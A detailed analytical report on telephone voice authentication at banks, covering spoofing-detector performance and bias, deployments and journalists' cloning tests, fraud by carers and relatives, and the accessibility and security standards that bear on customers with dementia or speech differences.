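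Replacing each score y with log(y / (1 − y)) fixes the problem. It turns 0.02 into −3.9, which is well below the threshold, and it made the winner's decisions much better. The change is easy to make, but somebody has to notice that it is needed.

Later, simpler systems have come close to the winning results. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an a-DCF of 0.092 from a system built on one speech model, better than all but one of the open entries. However, the system was trained on audio processed with seven codecs from the test set. A bank wouldn't have that advantage with a connection it had not anticipated.

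*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about one company's detector, quotes still lower EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four rival commercial products on ASVspoof 5 speech. The figures come from a public leaderboard, and according to the paper, nobody has documented which part of the test set the leaderboard uses. The figures suggest that good products now detect most of these fakes, but they don't show how the products would do on speech that their developers had never seen.

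### Unfamiliar generators, codecs and recordings

To test this, the organisers invited the teams behind the five best open entries in Track 1 to run the same systems on other collections, and four agreed. The test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed clips from each collection.

| Test recordings | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
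| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from online video | 6.9% | 14.7% |

These systems could detect the latest fakes but made about three times as many errors on fakes from 2015. Old attacks can still be hard to detect if a detector has not learned about them. Telephone transmission can't be the main reason for the failures, since the detectors did about as badly on the clean 2019 recordings as on the 2021 calls. The detectors had probably learned what genuine and fake speech sound like in one collection. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) likewise calls unseen methods of generating speech the hardest problem in the field, and notes that they can include methods whose speech isn't very good.

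More training data does not always improve detection. Wang, Delgado and colleagues trained one detector on different mixtures of the 2015, 2019 and 2024 data and tested it on 14 collections. Training on the 2015 and 2024 data gave the lowest average EER, 11.0%, but the rate ranged from 1.6% to 25.9% across the collections. Adding the 2019 data raised the average slightly.

A system built for the more recent WildSpoof challenge had the same difficulty. Its designers trained it on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech and fakes made from it. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports an a-DCF of 0.04 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

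A single new generator can also raise a detector's error rate sharply. In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) faked the voices of 50 members of the European Parliament with four programs. One detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 5.4% on speech from a voice-conversion program and 29.4% on speech from F5-TTS, a text-to-speech program. All three detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 also did worse overall than the two trained on the 2019 data, so a bank can't assume that newer training data gives a better detector.

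Codecs reduced detection performance more predictably. In ASVspoof 5, Encodec was the hardest codec, followed by those limited to telephone frequencies and then those that keep a wider range. In the closed condition, the best entry had a detection cost of 0.35 on Encodec speech and the next best had 0.55. The open entries did much better. Among the better half of them, the typical cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with every other codec.

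Benchmarks disagree on whether real speech that has passed through a neural codec such as Encodec counts as fake. Some cloning programs use a neural codec to produce their final audio, so a genuine recording that has passed through one can contain the same traces as a clone. ASVspoof 5 labels such a recording genuine, while other recent collections label it fake. A detector that did perfectly on one kind of test could fail the other. As phones and calling apps adopt neural codecs, or neural software that removes background noise, a bank will need detectors that tolerate these traces in a customer's voice.

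ASVspoof 5 is also entirely in English, and its speakers are reading books aloud, whereas a call to a bank has hesitations, unfinished sentences and sometimes a spouse prompting in the background. The volunteers who record audiobooks are presumably fluent readers, so results based on their speech may not hold for people with dyslexia who are reading out a prompt.

### Older, accented and disordered voices

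A detector can have a low average error on a benchmark and still keep flagging the same few people. This is hard to check with ASVspoof because, as Staněk and colleagues note, it gives little information about its speakers beyond an identity number. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) adds that studies of detectors rarely measure how errors differ between groups. ASVspoof papers use "false alarm" for accepting a fake, whereas here it means flagging a genuine caller.

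Age seems to affect detection, although it's unclear whether it leads to more missed fakes or more genuine speech being flagged as fake. For four of the five detectors that Staněk and colleagues tested, the EER was highest for speakers aged 70 or over. One detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 9.2% for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 16.7% for the oldest group, and another detector's EER rose from 12.3% to 20.3%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that detectors miss more fakes of older people. If so, older customers would be less protected, but their genuine speech would not necessarily be flagged more often. The study had only 50 speakers, with 25 genuine clips from each, and politicians used to public speaking are hardly typical of people over 70.

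*Bridging the Age Gap* found a larger effect. A wav2vec 2.0 detector had an EER of 12.9% on younger English speakers, 25.8% on English speakers over 60, and 28.3% on Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85. After training on older people's speech, the researchers' best system had an EER below 2% on both older groups, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the training data. But the English test set for older people appears to contain only two speakers, and all the fakes were real recordings passed through neural codecs, rather than new speech in a cloned voice.

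The evidence on false alarms is more direct for accents. The gap that Yadav and colleagues found between groups of men was even wider among women. At a threshold fixed in advance on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, the wav2vec 2.0 detector wrongly flagged South Asian women about 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women. The same detector had an EER of 0.23% on the benchmark.

Detectors may perform worse on disordered speech. On average, the six detectors in that study flagged 82% of genuine clips of people who stutter as fake. Their average EER was 36% on stuttered speech and 5% on the fluent speech in ASVspoof 2019. Stuttering can't explain the whole gap, because only the fluent speech was recorded in a studio, and one of the six detectors also flagged every crowdsourced recording. Whatever the cause, a detector that flags 82% of their genuine clips would be useless to people who stutter.

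Some detectors are likely to have trouble with such voices because of how they are designed. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes a detector that analyzes only prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Its designers concede that it could mistake people with a monotone voice or a speech disorder for synthetic speakers.

The closest thing to a test on dementia is *HCFD* (Akhtar, Girish and Singh, 2026). The researchers passed recordings from collections used to study Alzheimer's disease, depression and dysarthria through seven families of neural codec, then tested whether detectors could tell the originals from the copies. AASIST, trained on ordinary speech, correctly classified only 34% of the English Alzheimer's clips and 31% of the Chinese ones. Training it on similar recordings raised the English figure to 52%. A new detector the researchers designed for the purpose reached 97%, with an EER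 of 6.3%.

The 34% accuracy may have little to do with false alarms on customers with dementia. If the test pooled all seven codec families, the copies outnumbered the originals by at least seven to one, so the detector must have missed at least 60% of the copies. It could have scored 34% even if it accepted every genuine clip. The researchers don't report false alarms and missed copies separately. The English collection exists to help software detect Alzheimer's disease, so it must also include people without it, and the results don't separate the two groups. The test didn't include text-to-speech, voice conversion or replay.

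Nobody appears to have published how often detectors flag genuine callers with dementia or dyslexia, or how well they catch clones of these callers' voices.

If a group turns out to have more false alarms, a bank could give it a separate threshold. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites an earlier finding that separate thresholds for men and women narrowed the gap in false alarms by 54% to 75%. This would be harder to do for people with dementia, because a bank usually knows a customer's age and often their sex, but seldom whether they have been diagnosed with dementia.

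### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 use cloned voices. Its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, a respectable result on any of these benchmarks.

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | 100 | 95 |
| Genuine calls | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the bank's 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. On the Track 1 test set of ASVspoof 5, where four clips in five are fake, more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but far more of the speech at the bank is genuine, which creates more chances for false alarms. For half of the bank's alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,500.

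The burden would fall unevenly. If 20,000 of the calls came from customers with dementia, and the detector flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, those calls alone would produce 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of clones in the whole million calls. If each call were independent, a customer who rings once a month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 11% at the lower rate. The calls probably aren't independent. If the detector reacts to something lasting in a person's voice, such as a tremor or long pauses, most customers will never be flagged and a few will be flagged nearly every time they ring.

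## Evidence from banks and other deployed systems

Banks and government agencies have checked the voices of millions of callers since 2013, far more people than any laboratory has tested. They know how many customers finish enrolling and how often their systems reject genuine callers, but they have published few of these figures.

### Barclays, Lloyds and the missing figures for disabled customers

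Barclays introduced voice checks for its wealth management clients in spring 2013. Kopytoff (2013), in *Meet your new password*, reports that with the old security questions, about 10% of callers, many of them genuine, could not get into their accounts, and fraud was costing the bank a lot of money.

To enrol, a client repeated a phrase in one call and then rang again so Barclays could check that the system recognised them. On later calls the client gave an ID number to an agent, and the whole process took 40 to 60 seconds on average. Within weeks about 30,000 clients had signed up, and the bank said fewer than 1% of the calls had problems.

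The fall from 10% to under 1% is less impressive than it looks because the two figures describe different callers. The first includes impostors, who were supposed to fail. The second covers only clients who chose to enrol and whom the system should already have recognised on the second call, so people whose voices it could not match had probably dropped out before the count began. A few weeks is also too short for anyone's voice to change much. If 1% of calls came from clients with dementia and 30% of those calls failed, they would have added only 0.3 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

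About 5% of clients objected to the voice check and kept using security questions. When Barclays later extended the check to ordinary telephone banking, it enrolled everybody automatically and asked them on their next call whether they wanted to opt out, according to ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*. Automatic enrolment helps customers who could not manage to sign up themselves, but someone with dementia may not understand the offer. HMRC, the UK tax office, later had trouble over consent. A consultant told Kopytoff that people in focus groups felt betrayed by companies that recorded their voices without warning.

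Lloyds has never said what its pilot found about the vulnerable customers it was meant to cover. If 1% of the 50,000 customers had dementia, those 500 people would be enough for a useful estimate of how often the system rejected them, provided Lloyds knew which customers they were. Lloyds Bank now tells people with a speech impairment only that it "may be possible" for them to enrol.

Providers mostly publish figures on how many people use the service, and none appears to have published enrolment, rejection or fraud figures for disabled customers. HSBC UK (2021) reported 2.8 million active users and about 14,000 new enrolments a week. Services Australia runs Centrelink, which pays pensions and benefits, so many of its callers are old or disabled. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that Centrelink callers used voice verification 56,000 times each working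 day in 2021–22. That was 39% of calls to Centrelink's main numbers, compared with 11.4% of calls about child support. The higher share could mean that the check suits most people, or just that Centrelink's callers ring more often and have had more chances to enrol.

Customers who can't use voice login may not learn why. In a decision about Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds, the Financial Ombudsman Service noted that voice recognition is "not suitable or effective for every customer". It found that Halifax had not acted unfairly by refusing to tell one customer why he could not use it. Banks have some reason to keep quiet about their security, but a daughter needs that explanation to work out whether her father's voice has changed too much or he just needs to enrol again.

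One research project, AirID from London Metropolitan University, set out to help such customers by letting people bank through a voice assistant using only their voice. Innovate UK Business Connect's *AirID* names elderly people and people with limited ability to operate electronic devices among the system's intended users. Lloyds took ownership of the technology and paid for tests with users in the UK and abroad. Those tests could have shown whether older people manage to enrol and log in, but no results appear to be public.

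### What the fraud counts measure

HSBC UK also said in 2021 that Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year, and that since its launch in 2016 it had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million. The bank was promoting the service and did not explain how it calculated these figures. The total since launch comes to about £22,800 per call, which may be closer to the balances in the accounts than to what the callers could have stolen.

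More importantly, a count of the impostors a bank caught leaves out the ones it missed. HSBC said that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice", which would make the number missed very small, but by then researchers had been cloning voices for years. HSBC also compares new callers with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints. This should work well against a criminal who calls repeatedly in the same voice, but it is unlikely to catch a good clone, which sounds like the victim rather than the criminal.

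HSBC also reported a 50% fall in telephone banking fraud over the year, but described it inconsistently, once as a fall in the rate of attempts and once as a fall in reported fraud. Either could have happened because Voice ID deterred criminals, but they may instead have moved to other methods, such as persuading customers to send the money themselves. The pandemic had also changed how people banked.

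The same announcement allows a rough estimate of how rare impostors are. HSBC's new voice response system was taking over 450,000 calls a week, or about 23 million a year. The 43,000 fraudulent calls over five years average 8,600 a year, so about one call in 2,700 would be fraudulent. The two counts cover different periods and perhaps different callers, and the estimate leaves out impostors the system missed. But even if the true rate were ten times as high, it would be far below the one in twenty that the ASVspoof 5 organisers assume for fakes, and most of HSBC's impostors presumably did not use fake speech.

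HSBC's claim that Voice ID is safer than PINs and passwords may still be right for the usual impostor, a stranger with stolen personal details. SSA's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) reports that about 40% of direct deposit fraud involving US benefits is associated with phone calls to change bank details. The agency concluded that asking callers identifying questions was no longer enough. A voice check could stop many of these callers even if a good clone could fool it.

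### Three tests by journalists

The best-known failures of live voice checks come from tests by reporters. In 2017 Dan Simmons of the BBC opened an HSBC account and enrolled in Voice ID, and his non-identical twin, Joe, then rang the bank and imitated him. Joe gave the account details and date of birth, said "My voice is my password", and got in on the eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the bank offered him the chance to move money between accounts, though he couldn't withdraw any. The system also let a BBC colleague keep trying after 20 deliberate failures in 12 minutes.

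HSBC replied that twins have similar voiceprints and that Voice ID had significantly reduced fraud. It later began blocking callers after three failed attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*. That limit would have stopped this attack, but it also makes genuine customers whose voices have changed more likely to be locked out.

Non-identical twins are no more alike genetically than other brothers, so ordinary siblings might be able to do the same, though being the same age probably helped the Simmons twins. Their success does not contradict the Finnish experiment in which amateur mimics failed, because that experiment did not test relatives.

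The other two tests used cloned voices. In 2023 Joseph Cox, a writer for Vice, recorded five minutes of speech and uploaded it to a free voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that Cox had to adjust the method, for example by generating a longer passage to make the rhythm more natural. He then used the clone to get into his Lloyds account, where he could see the balances and a list of recent transactions. Lloyds normally also has callers enter account details before saying the passphrase. The article includes no response from Lloyds. ElevenLabs did not comment, although it had said earlier that new safeguards reduced misuse.

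Soon afterwards, a Guardian Australia reporter used four minutes of audio to get into their own Centrelink account. An attacker would also need the customer's reference number, but Cyber Daily points out that Centrelink prints it on its letters, so people do not guard it like a password. Services Australia continued to tell customers that the system could detect recordings and impersonators.

Its supplier, Microsoft-owned Nuance, responded to the Guardian by citing a blog post that claimed 86% to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If that is the share of clones detected, 1% to 14% would get through. Nuance had a commercial interest in the claim, and the figure doesn't show how many genuine callers the detector wrongly flags.

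| | HSBC, 2017 | Lloyds, 2023 | Centrelink, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account | The tester's twin's | The tester's own | The tester's own |
| False voice | Live imitation | Clone from five minutes of speech | Clone from four minutes of speech |
| Other details needed | Account details, date of birth | Account details | Customer reference number |
| Attempts | Eight | More than one version of the clone | Not disclosed |
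| Provider's response | Limit of three attempts | No published change to the passphrase | Said the system was secure |

None of these tests can show how often an attack would succeed. Each used one voice and a willing customer, and a reporter whose attempt failed would have had much less reason to publish it. The experiment by Wang and colleagues on an unnamed nationwide bank is better evidence of the success rate. Voice clones of more than 69% of victims got past the bank's authentication.

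The journalists who ran the tests already knew the account details. A relative or carer may well have seen the customer's letters and know their date of birth, so the tests are still relevant to attacks by people close to the customer. People often play down the tests because of this prior knowledge, but the objection is fair only for attacks by strangers, who would have to steal the details or trick the customer into giving them away.

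Access limited to a list of transactions is also a risk. Banks use recent payments as security questions, so someone who gets in by voice and reads the list could later answer them. They could also ring the customer and pose convincingly as the bank.

### Which providers still use voice checks

The providers whose systems the journalists fooled kept offering voice authentication. HSBC's system had half a million users at the time of the twin test and more than five times as many four years later.

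| Provider | Position in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lloyds and Bank of Scotland | Still offering Voice ID in November 2026 |
| Halifax | Still offering it in August 2026 |
| HSBC UK | Still letting customers register in May 2026 |
| HSBC, Channel Islands and Isle of Man | Still enrolling customers in July 2026 |
| HSBC, United Arab Emirates | Keeping Voice ID and adding security controls, August 2026 |
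| Australian Taxation Office (ATO) | Still enrolling callers in January 2026 |
| UK government | Trying out a new enrolment process in February 2025 |

Lloyds and Bank of Scotland use the same passphrase, and both promise that only the customer will be able to reach their account information by voice. Halifax gives users of speech synthesisers the same advice as Lloyds. HSBC customers in the UK can register once they have a telephone security number, and those in the Channel Islands and Isle of Man no longer need that number on later calls. The UK government made the most optimistic claim when it told callers, in its *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* (updated in February 2025), that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen", although Cox had used a cloned voice to get into a bank account two years earlier.

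HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs* for customers in the United Arab Emirates are more cautious. They describe imitation as extremely difficult and say that the bank is adding new controls against fraud. They also say that nobody under 18 can enrol, because young people's voices change so fast that the system would often reject them and they would have to keep re-enrolling. The same reasoning could apply to some customers with dementia.

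The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) does allow for voices that change. Under its *Privacy notice* (2026), callers can ask an operator to delete their voiceprint and enrol a new one. This suits people who realise why the system has rejected them, but someone with dementia may know only that they can no longer get through. The alternative to using a voiceprint is to answer a series of questions on every call.

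New services have continued to appear. Bank of Ireland, which takes more than 11,000 calls a day, announced in May 2024 that it would add voice checks (Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). In Italy, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) examined in October how safe voice recognition is, and banks explained how they limit improper access with cloned voices. These banks evidently now regard cloning as a risk to manage, which differs considerably from HSBC's position in 2021.

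Suppliers have moved in different directions. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon stopped taking new customers for its Connect Voice ID in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. One consultant attributed the exit to Amazon's lack of knowledge and investment, so it is weak evidence that voice checks in general have failed. Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced a public preview, due on 31 August 2026, of voice checks for its call-centre software, with one-time passwords as an optional extra.

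A change of supplier could affect customers with dementia more than anyone else. Voiceprints made by one model generally don't work with another, because each network represents voices differently. Unless the bank has kept the original recordings and can make new voiceprints from them, every customer has to enrol again. Someone who enrolled with a mild impairment may be unable to do so a few years later.

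### Frauds that deceive a person

News reports about cloned voices often group together two different crimes. In one, a criminal plays synthetic speech to a bank's speaker verification system, which accepts it as the customer's voice. In the other, a criminal uses a cloned voice to deceive a person, who then moves the money. A better verifier or spoofing detector at the bank would not prevent the second crime.

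In the largest recent case in banking, fraudsters deceived Paolo Molesini, the chairman of Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm, Fideuram. In February 2026 he received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two sources who said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. After the call, Molesini told the finance department to make transfers totalling €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

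Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) adds that Molesini knew the lawyer and thought he recognised him, and that the money left within a few hours. Neither account mentions a speaker-verification system. The cloned voice had to convince one man, who had already received the fake message. Fideuram noticed irregularities quickly, and authorities in three countries helped to recover about €53 million. Another €36 million is still missing, and these rounded figures leave about €6 million unaccounted for. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

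The case is good evidence that a cloned voice can fool someone who knows the real speaker, but it provides no evidence about whether Lloyds' or HSBC's software would have accepted the clone.

Ordinary customers lose money in the same way. In November 2026 an Italian pensioner ordered a transfer to fraudsters after a call in a voice like his daughter's, according to Zazoom's *‘Clonano’ la voce della figlia per farsi fare un bonifico-truffa* (2026). A voice check by his bank would not have stopped the payment, because it would have correctly identified him as the customer.

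Industry totals usually mix these crimes together. Italtel's *Vishing* cites over 38,000 cases of phone fraud in Italy in 2024, with losses of more than €52 million, or about €1,400 per case. Italtel has a commercial interest in the problem, although the figures come from CERTFin, the Italian financial sector's cybersecurity body. They cover phone fraud in general, so they can't be used to count cloned voices, let alone failed voice checks. A single case can also distort an annual figure, since Fideuram's transfers alone came to almost twice the 2024 total.

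A voice check therefore does quite different amounts of good depending on who is on the line:

| What happens | Whose voice reaches the bank | Can a voice check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger rings with stolen details | The stranger's | Usually |
| Someone plays a recording or a clone | An imitation of the customer's | Only if the bank also detects false speech, or the copy is poor |
| A helper takes over once the customer has passed | The customer's, then the helper's | Only if the system goes on listening |
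| A fraudster persuades the customer to pay | The customer's | No |

### Relatives and carers

Security designers mostly plan for misuse by strangers. For a customer with dementia, the person best placed to misuse the account may be someone who helps with it, and most of the obstacles that slow a stranger hardly hinder a helper.

An attacker could be a nephew who visits his aunt every week, dials the bank for her, knows her date of birth and has seen her bank card. Her passphrase is the same every time, so he can record it on his own phone when she says it on speakerphone and play it back later. If the bank also checks the telephone line, he can ring from her living room, and if it calls back, he can answer. If he needs her to say something else, he has hours of her conversation from which to clone her voice.

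A dishonest nephew may not need a recording of his aunt's voice. With an active system, she can say the passphrase herself and then hand him the telephone. A passive system that kept checking throughout the call might detect the change of speaker, but it would respond the same way if an honest nephew took over because she had lost track of the conversation. Many carers manage the finances of the person they look after, so a bank that treated every second voice as a warning would mostly inconvenience people who are helping.

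Theft by helpers through these routes is plausible given how the systems work, but the published figures don't show how often it happens. HSBC's figure of 43,000 fraudulent calls is not broken down by who made them, and fraud using a passphrase recorded at home is among the kinds the bank is least likely to have caught. A victim who can't follow her bank statements may never complain, or may tell only the helper who stole from her.

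Voice login could also make fraud harder to dispute. After the twin test, Vladimiro Sassone, a security expert at the University of Southampton, asked the BBC how customers would prove that someone else had got into their account, "especially if the bank is claiming the system is perfect". This may be especially hard for customers with dementia, who may not be sure whether they rang that day, when the bank's records show that the voice matched. Banks that use voice checks for these customers should keep the recording of any disputed call, so that an investigator can look for signs of playback, and should not treat the match as proof that the customer made the call.

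Limiting what a voice check unlocks would reduce the harm. In 2013 Barclays let its clients use the check for simple enquiries, such as asking for a balance, but not to transfer or withdraw money. This limit would suit a customer who mainly wants to know whether her pension has arrived, though the nephew could still learn how much she has and what she spends it on. Giving him access in his own name, with his own voiceprint, would be better in one respect, because the bank would have a record of which calls were his.

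### When the genuine customer is following instructions

Voice authentication doesn't stop a fraudster who persuades the customer to make the call. Suppose a man rings an elderly woman on her mobile, says thieves have got into her account, and tells her to ring the bank on her landline and move her savings somewhere safe. He stays on the mobile and tells her what to say. She rings the right number from her usual line and speaks in her own voice, so she passes every check, including a perfect spoofing detector.

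A voice match may even do some harm, because staff who see that the system has confirmed the caller's identity have less reason to be suspicious. They also no longer need to ask the minute or two of questions that might have helped them notice something was wrong. Kopytoff reported a related worry in 2013 from David Pollino, who worked on fraud prevention at Bank of the West. Pollino thought that customers found it reassuring to be asked questions and might take their absence for lax security.

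A bank could look for signs of coaching, such as long pauses before simple answers or somebody talking in the background. Both signs are unreliable in this group. A caller with dementia may pause to find a word, and the background voice may be a relative reminding them why they called.

Checks on the payment are more likely to work because they don't depend on how the customer sounds. The bank can hold a large transfer to a new recipient until the next day, or ring a person she chose before anyone had a reason to pressure her. Neither check requires her to remember anything at the time. But the delay would be a nuisance if she were buying a car, and the person she chose could be the wrong one, so a bank would want to reserve these checks for payments she could not afford to lose.

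## Standards, legal duties and other ways to log in

Several bodies set different rules on how organisations may check a customer's identity. Accessibility rules discourage memory tests, US security rules forbid voice matching, and European data protection law lets people refuse to give a voiceprint. A bank can follow one set and still break another, most easily when the customer has dementia.

### Login rules for websites

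The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which W3C publishes, have two criteria on logging in. Criterion 3.3.8 belongs to the middle level, AA. It says that no step of a login may require a cognitive function test unless the site does at least one of these things:

- It offers another method that doesn't involve such a test.
- It provides a mechanism that helps, such as letting a password manager fill in the password or letting the user paste a code.
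- It only asks the user to recognise objects, such as cars in photographs.
- It only asks the user to pick out a picture or recording they gave the site earlier.

The last two exceptions are compromises, since some people can't do these tasks either. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes the stricter criterion, which removes both exceptions.

Because 3.3.8 applies to "any step" of authentication, a site that lets the browser fill in the password but makes the user retype a texted code fails the criterion. So does a site with an easy login but a memory test for anybody who has to recover the account. The criterion doesn't apply to opening an account, so a difficult enrolment would not breach it.

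W3C gives fingerprints, faces and typing rhythm as examples of biometrics, but doesn't say how it would class a voice check on a website. A passive check should pass, because the user has nothing to remember. Recalling a passphrase looks like a memory test, and repeating a string of digits comes close to transcription.

Both criteria cover only web content. A bank whose website fails 3.3.8 by asking for the third and fifth characters of a password can ask for the same characters by telephone without breaching WCAG.

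### Laws that reach the telephone

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that has applied since June 2025, covers consumer banking services, not just bank websites. Banks must identify customers by methods that are "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". That wording comes from web accessibility, and the Act doesn't specify whether a spoken password test meets the requirement. For products such as cash machines and smartphones, the Act also requires an alternative to biometric identification. Although the UK has left the EU, British banks must comply when they serve consumers in EU countries.

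The main law in Great Britain is the Equality Act 2010, which requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments where their usual practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Dementia will normally count as a disability, and dyslexia will if it has a substantial, long-term effect on everyday activities. Providers have to plan for disabled customers in advance instead of waiting for a complaint, which is important because banks seldom know who has dementia. Voice login could be a reasonable adjustment for a customer who can't remember a password. For a customer whose voice has changed, the adjustment would be a way to log in without voice authentication.

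In *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025), an assessment of its current voice check, HMRC accepts that a disability may prevent some customers from recording a voiceprint and says they will answer security questions as usual. That works for someone with a speech impairment and a good memory, but someone with dementia would be back to the questions that voice login was supposed to replace. HMRC also found no evidence of a specific impact on carers, although only the account holder can enrol, and it decided against a full assessment.

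HMRC offers a better option than security questions: its Extra Support Team can ring people back about complicated queries or arrange to see them at home. In the year to March 2026, 227,734 customers received extra support, and 865 appointments took place face to face (HMRC, 2026). These figures cover every kind of difficulty, so they don't show how many people needed help because they couldn't get past an identity check.

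British banks also answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Under its 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, firms should design services to allow for causes of vulnerability, including poor health and low capability. Since 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. For voice login, a bank would probably have to count false rejections among customers it knows to be vulnerable. But the FCA doesn't set a maximum false rejection rate, and banks don't have to publish what they find.

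A UK government report found similar shortcomings among providers of online identity checks, both in their alternatives to biometrics and in their testing across demographic groups (described in McConvey, 2026, *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*).

### Why NIST forbids voice

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow fingerprints, faces and irises under certain conditions but ban voice. NIST gives no separate reason for the ban, but its general objections to biometrics apply well to voice. Biometrics aren't secret, and other people can often obtain them online or without consent. The usual false-acceptance rate measures how often a system accepts strangers who aren't imitating the customer, so it doesn't measure resistance to impersonation. Biometrics are also hard to revoke, since a customer can't replace a stolen voice the way they would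 a password.

Most telephone voice checks would struggle to meet NIST's other conditions even if it lifted the ban.

| NIST's condition | A typical telephone voice check |
|---|---|
| Combine the biometric with a physical device | A passphrase and an account number don't qualify; adding a check on the customer's phone might |
| Accept at most one stranger in 10,000, in every demographic group | Winterlight's 3.1% equal error rate for Alzheimer's patients was at a far looser setting |
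| Accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks (recommended) | Clones of more than 69% of victims got into one bank within three attempts |
| Authenticate the sensor or device if matching takes place centrally | The bank can't authenticate the microphone in a landline handset |
| Always offer a method without biometrics | Usually available, but often a memory test |

The false-acceptance limit gives little protection against cloning, since Hong and colleagues' laboratory system was set to the same limit and still accepted 43% to 83% of clones.

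NIST recommends that the system wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. It requires a single fixed matching threshold because it considers separate thresholds for demographic groups unworkable, which would rule out a lower threshold for customers with dementia. NIST lets systems update a stored template as a person changes, which would help with ageing voices if NIST didn't ban voice authentication.

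Even a 7% success rate per attack is safe only because NIST also requires a physical device. Systems with a spoofing detector may allow ten failures in a row before imposing a delay. If each attack had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because attempts with the same cloned voice are not independent. In either case, an attacker without the customer's device would fail.

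The NIST guidelines do not bind British banks. They are for US government services, and *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) states that they are not meant to constrain standards written for other purposes. They do influence private companies, however. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, now has criteria based on the 2025 version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

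### European payment rules

EU payment law, by contrast, allows voice as one element of authentication. It requires strong customer authentication for most online payments and online access to accounts, which means at least two independent elements from different categories: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The European Banking Authority (EBA) includes voice recognition in the last category, along with fingerprints, faces and typing patterns. The UK has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU.

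The rules require a biometric to have a "very low probability" of accepting an unauthorised person as the payer, but they don't set a numerical limit. A bank that tested its system only against strangers speaking in their own voices could easily claim to comply, even if the system often accepted cloned voices.

These requirements have little effect on telephone banking. According to the preamble to the EU's 2015 payment services directive, telephone orders don't need the same level of protection as electronic ones. A bank can therefore accept a passphrase and an account number on a call, even though the account number isn't secret and the voice would count as only one authentication element online.

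Strong authentication can shut people out, for example if every method needs a smartphone, so the FCA has told firms they may need to provide several methods. The European Commission proposed in 2023 that every customer, including people with disabilities and older people, should have a method suited to their situation, and that no bank should require customers to own a smartphone to authenticate.

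### How an ISO spoofing test works

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attacks, the formal term for attempts to spoof a biometric sensor. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry certification scheme, require separate tests for detecting these attacks and for biometric matching.

A laboratory first prepares several kinds of attack, such as a recording played through a phone and clones made with two different programs. It then presents each kind to the system many times, along with live speech from genuine users. The laboratory reports what share of each kind of attack the detector missed and what share of genuine speech the detector flagged. It also reports how often the whole system accepted an attack as the targeted person. This figure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which NIST wants below 7%.

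Reporting each kind of attack separately reveals weaknesses that an average can hide. Suppose a system accepts 2 of 100 replayed recordings, 3 of 100 voice clones from one program and 13 of 100 from another. The average is 6%, which looks like a pass, but an attacker who chose the second program would get in 13% of the time.

A spoofing test also needs enough attempts. If a laboratory sees no successful attacks in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be above 7%, because a system with a 7% rate would resist 20 independent attacks about 23% of the time. The laboratory would need 42 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was below 7%.

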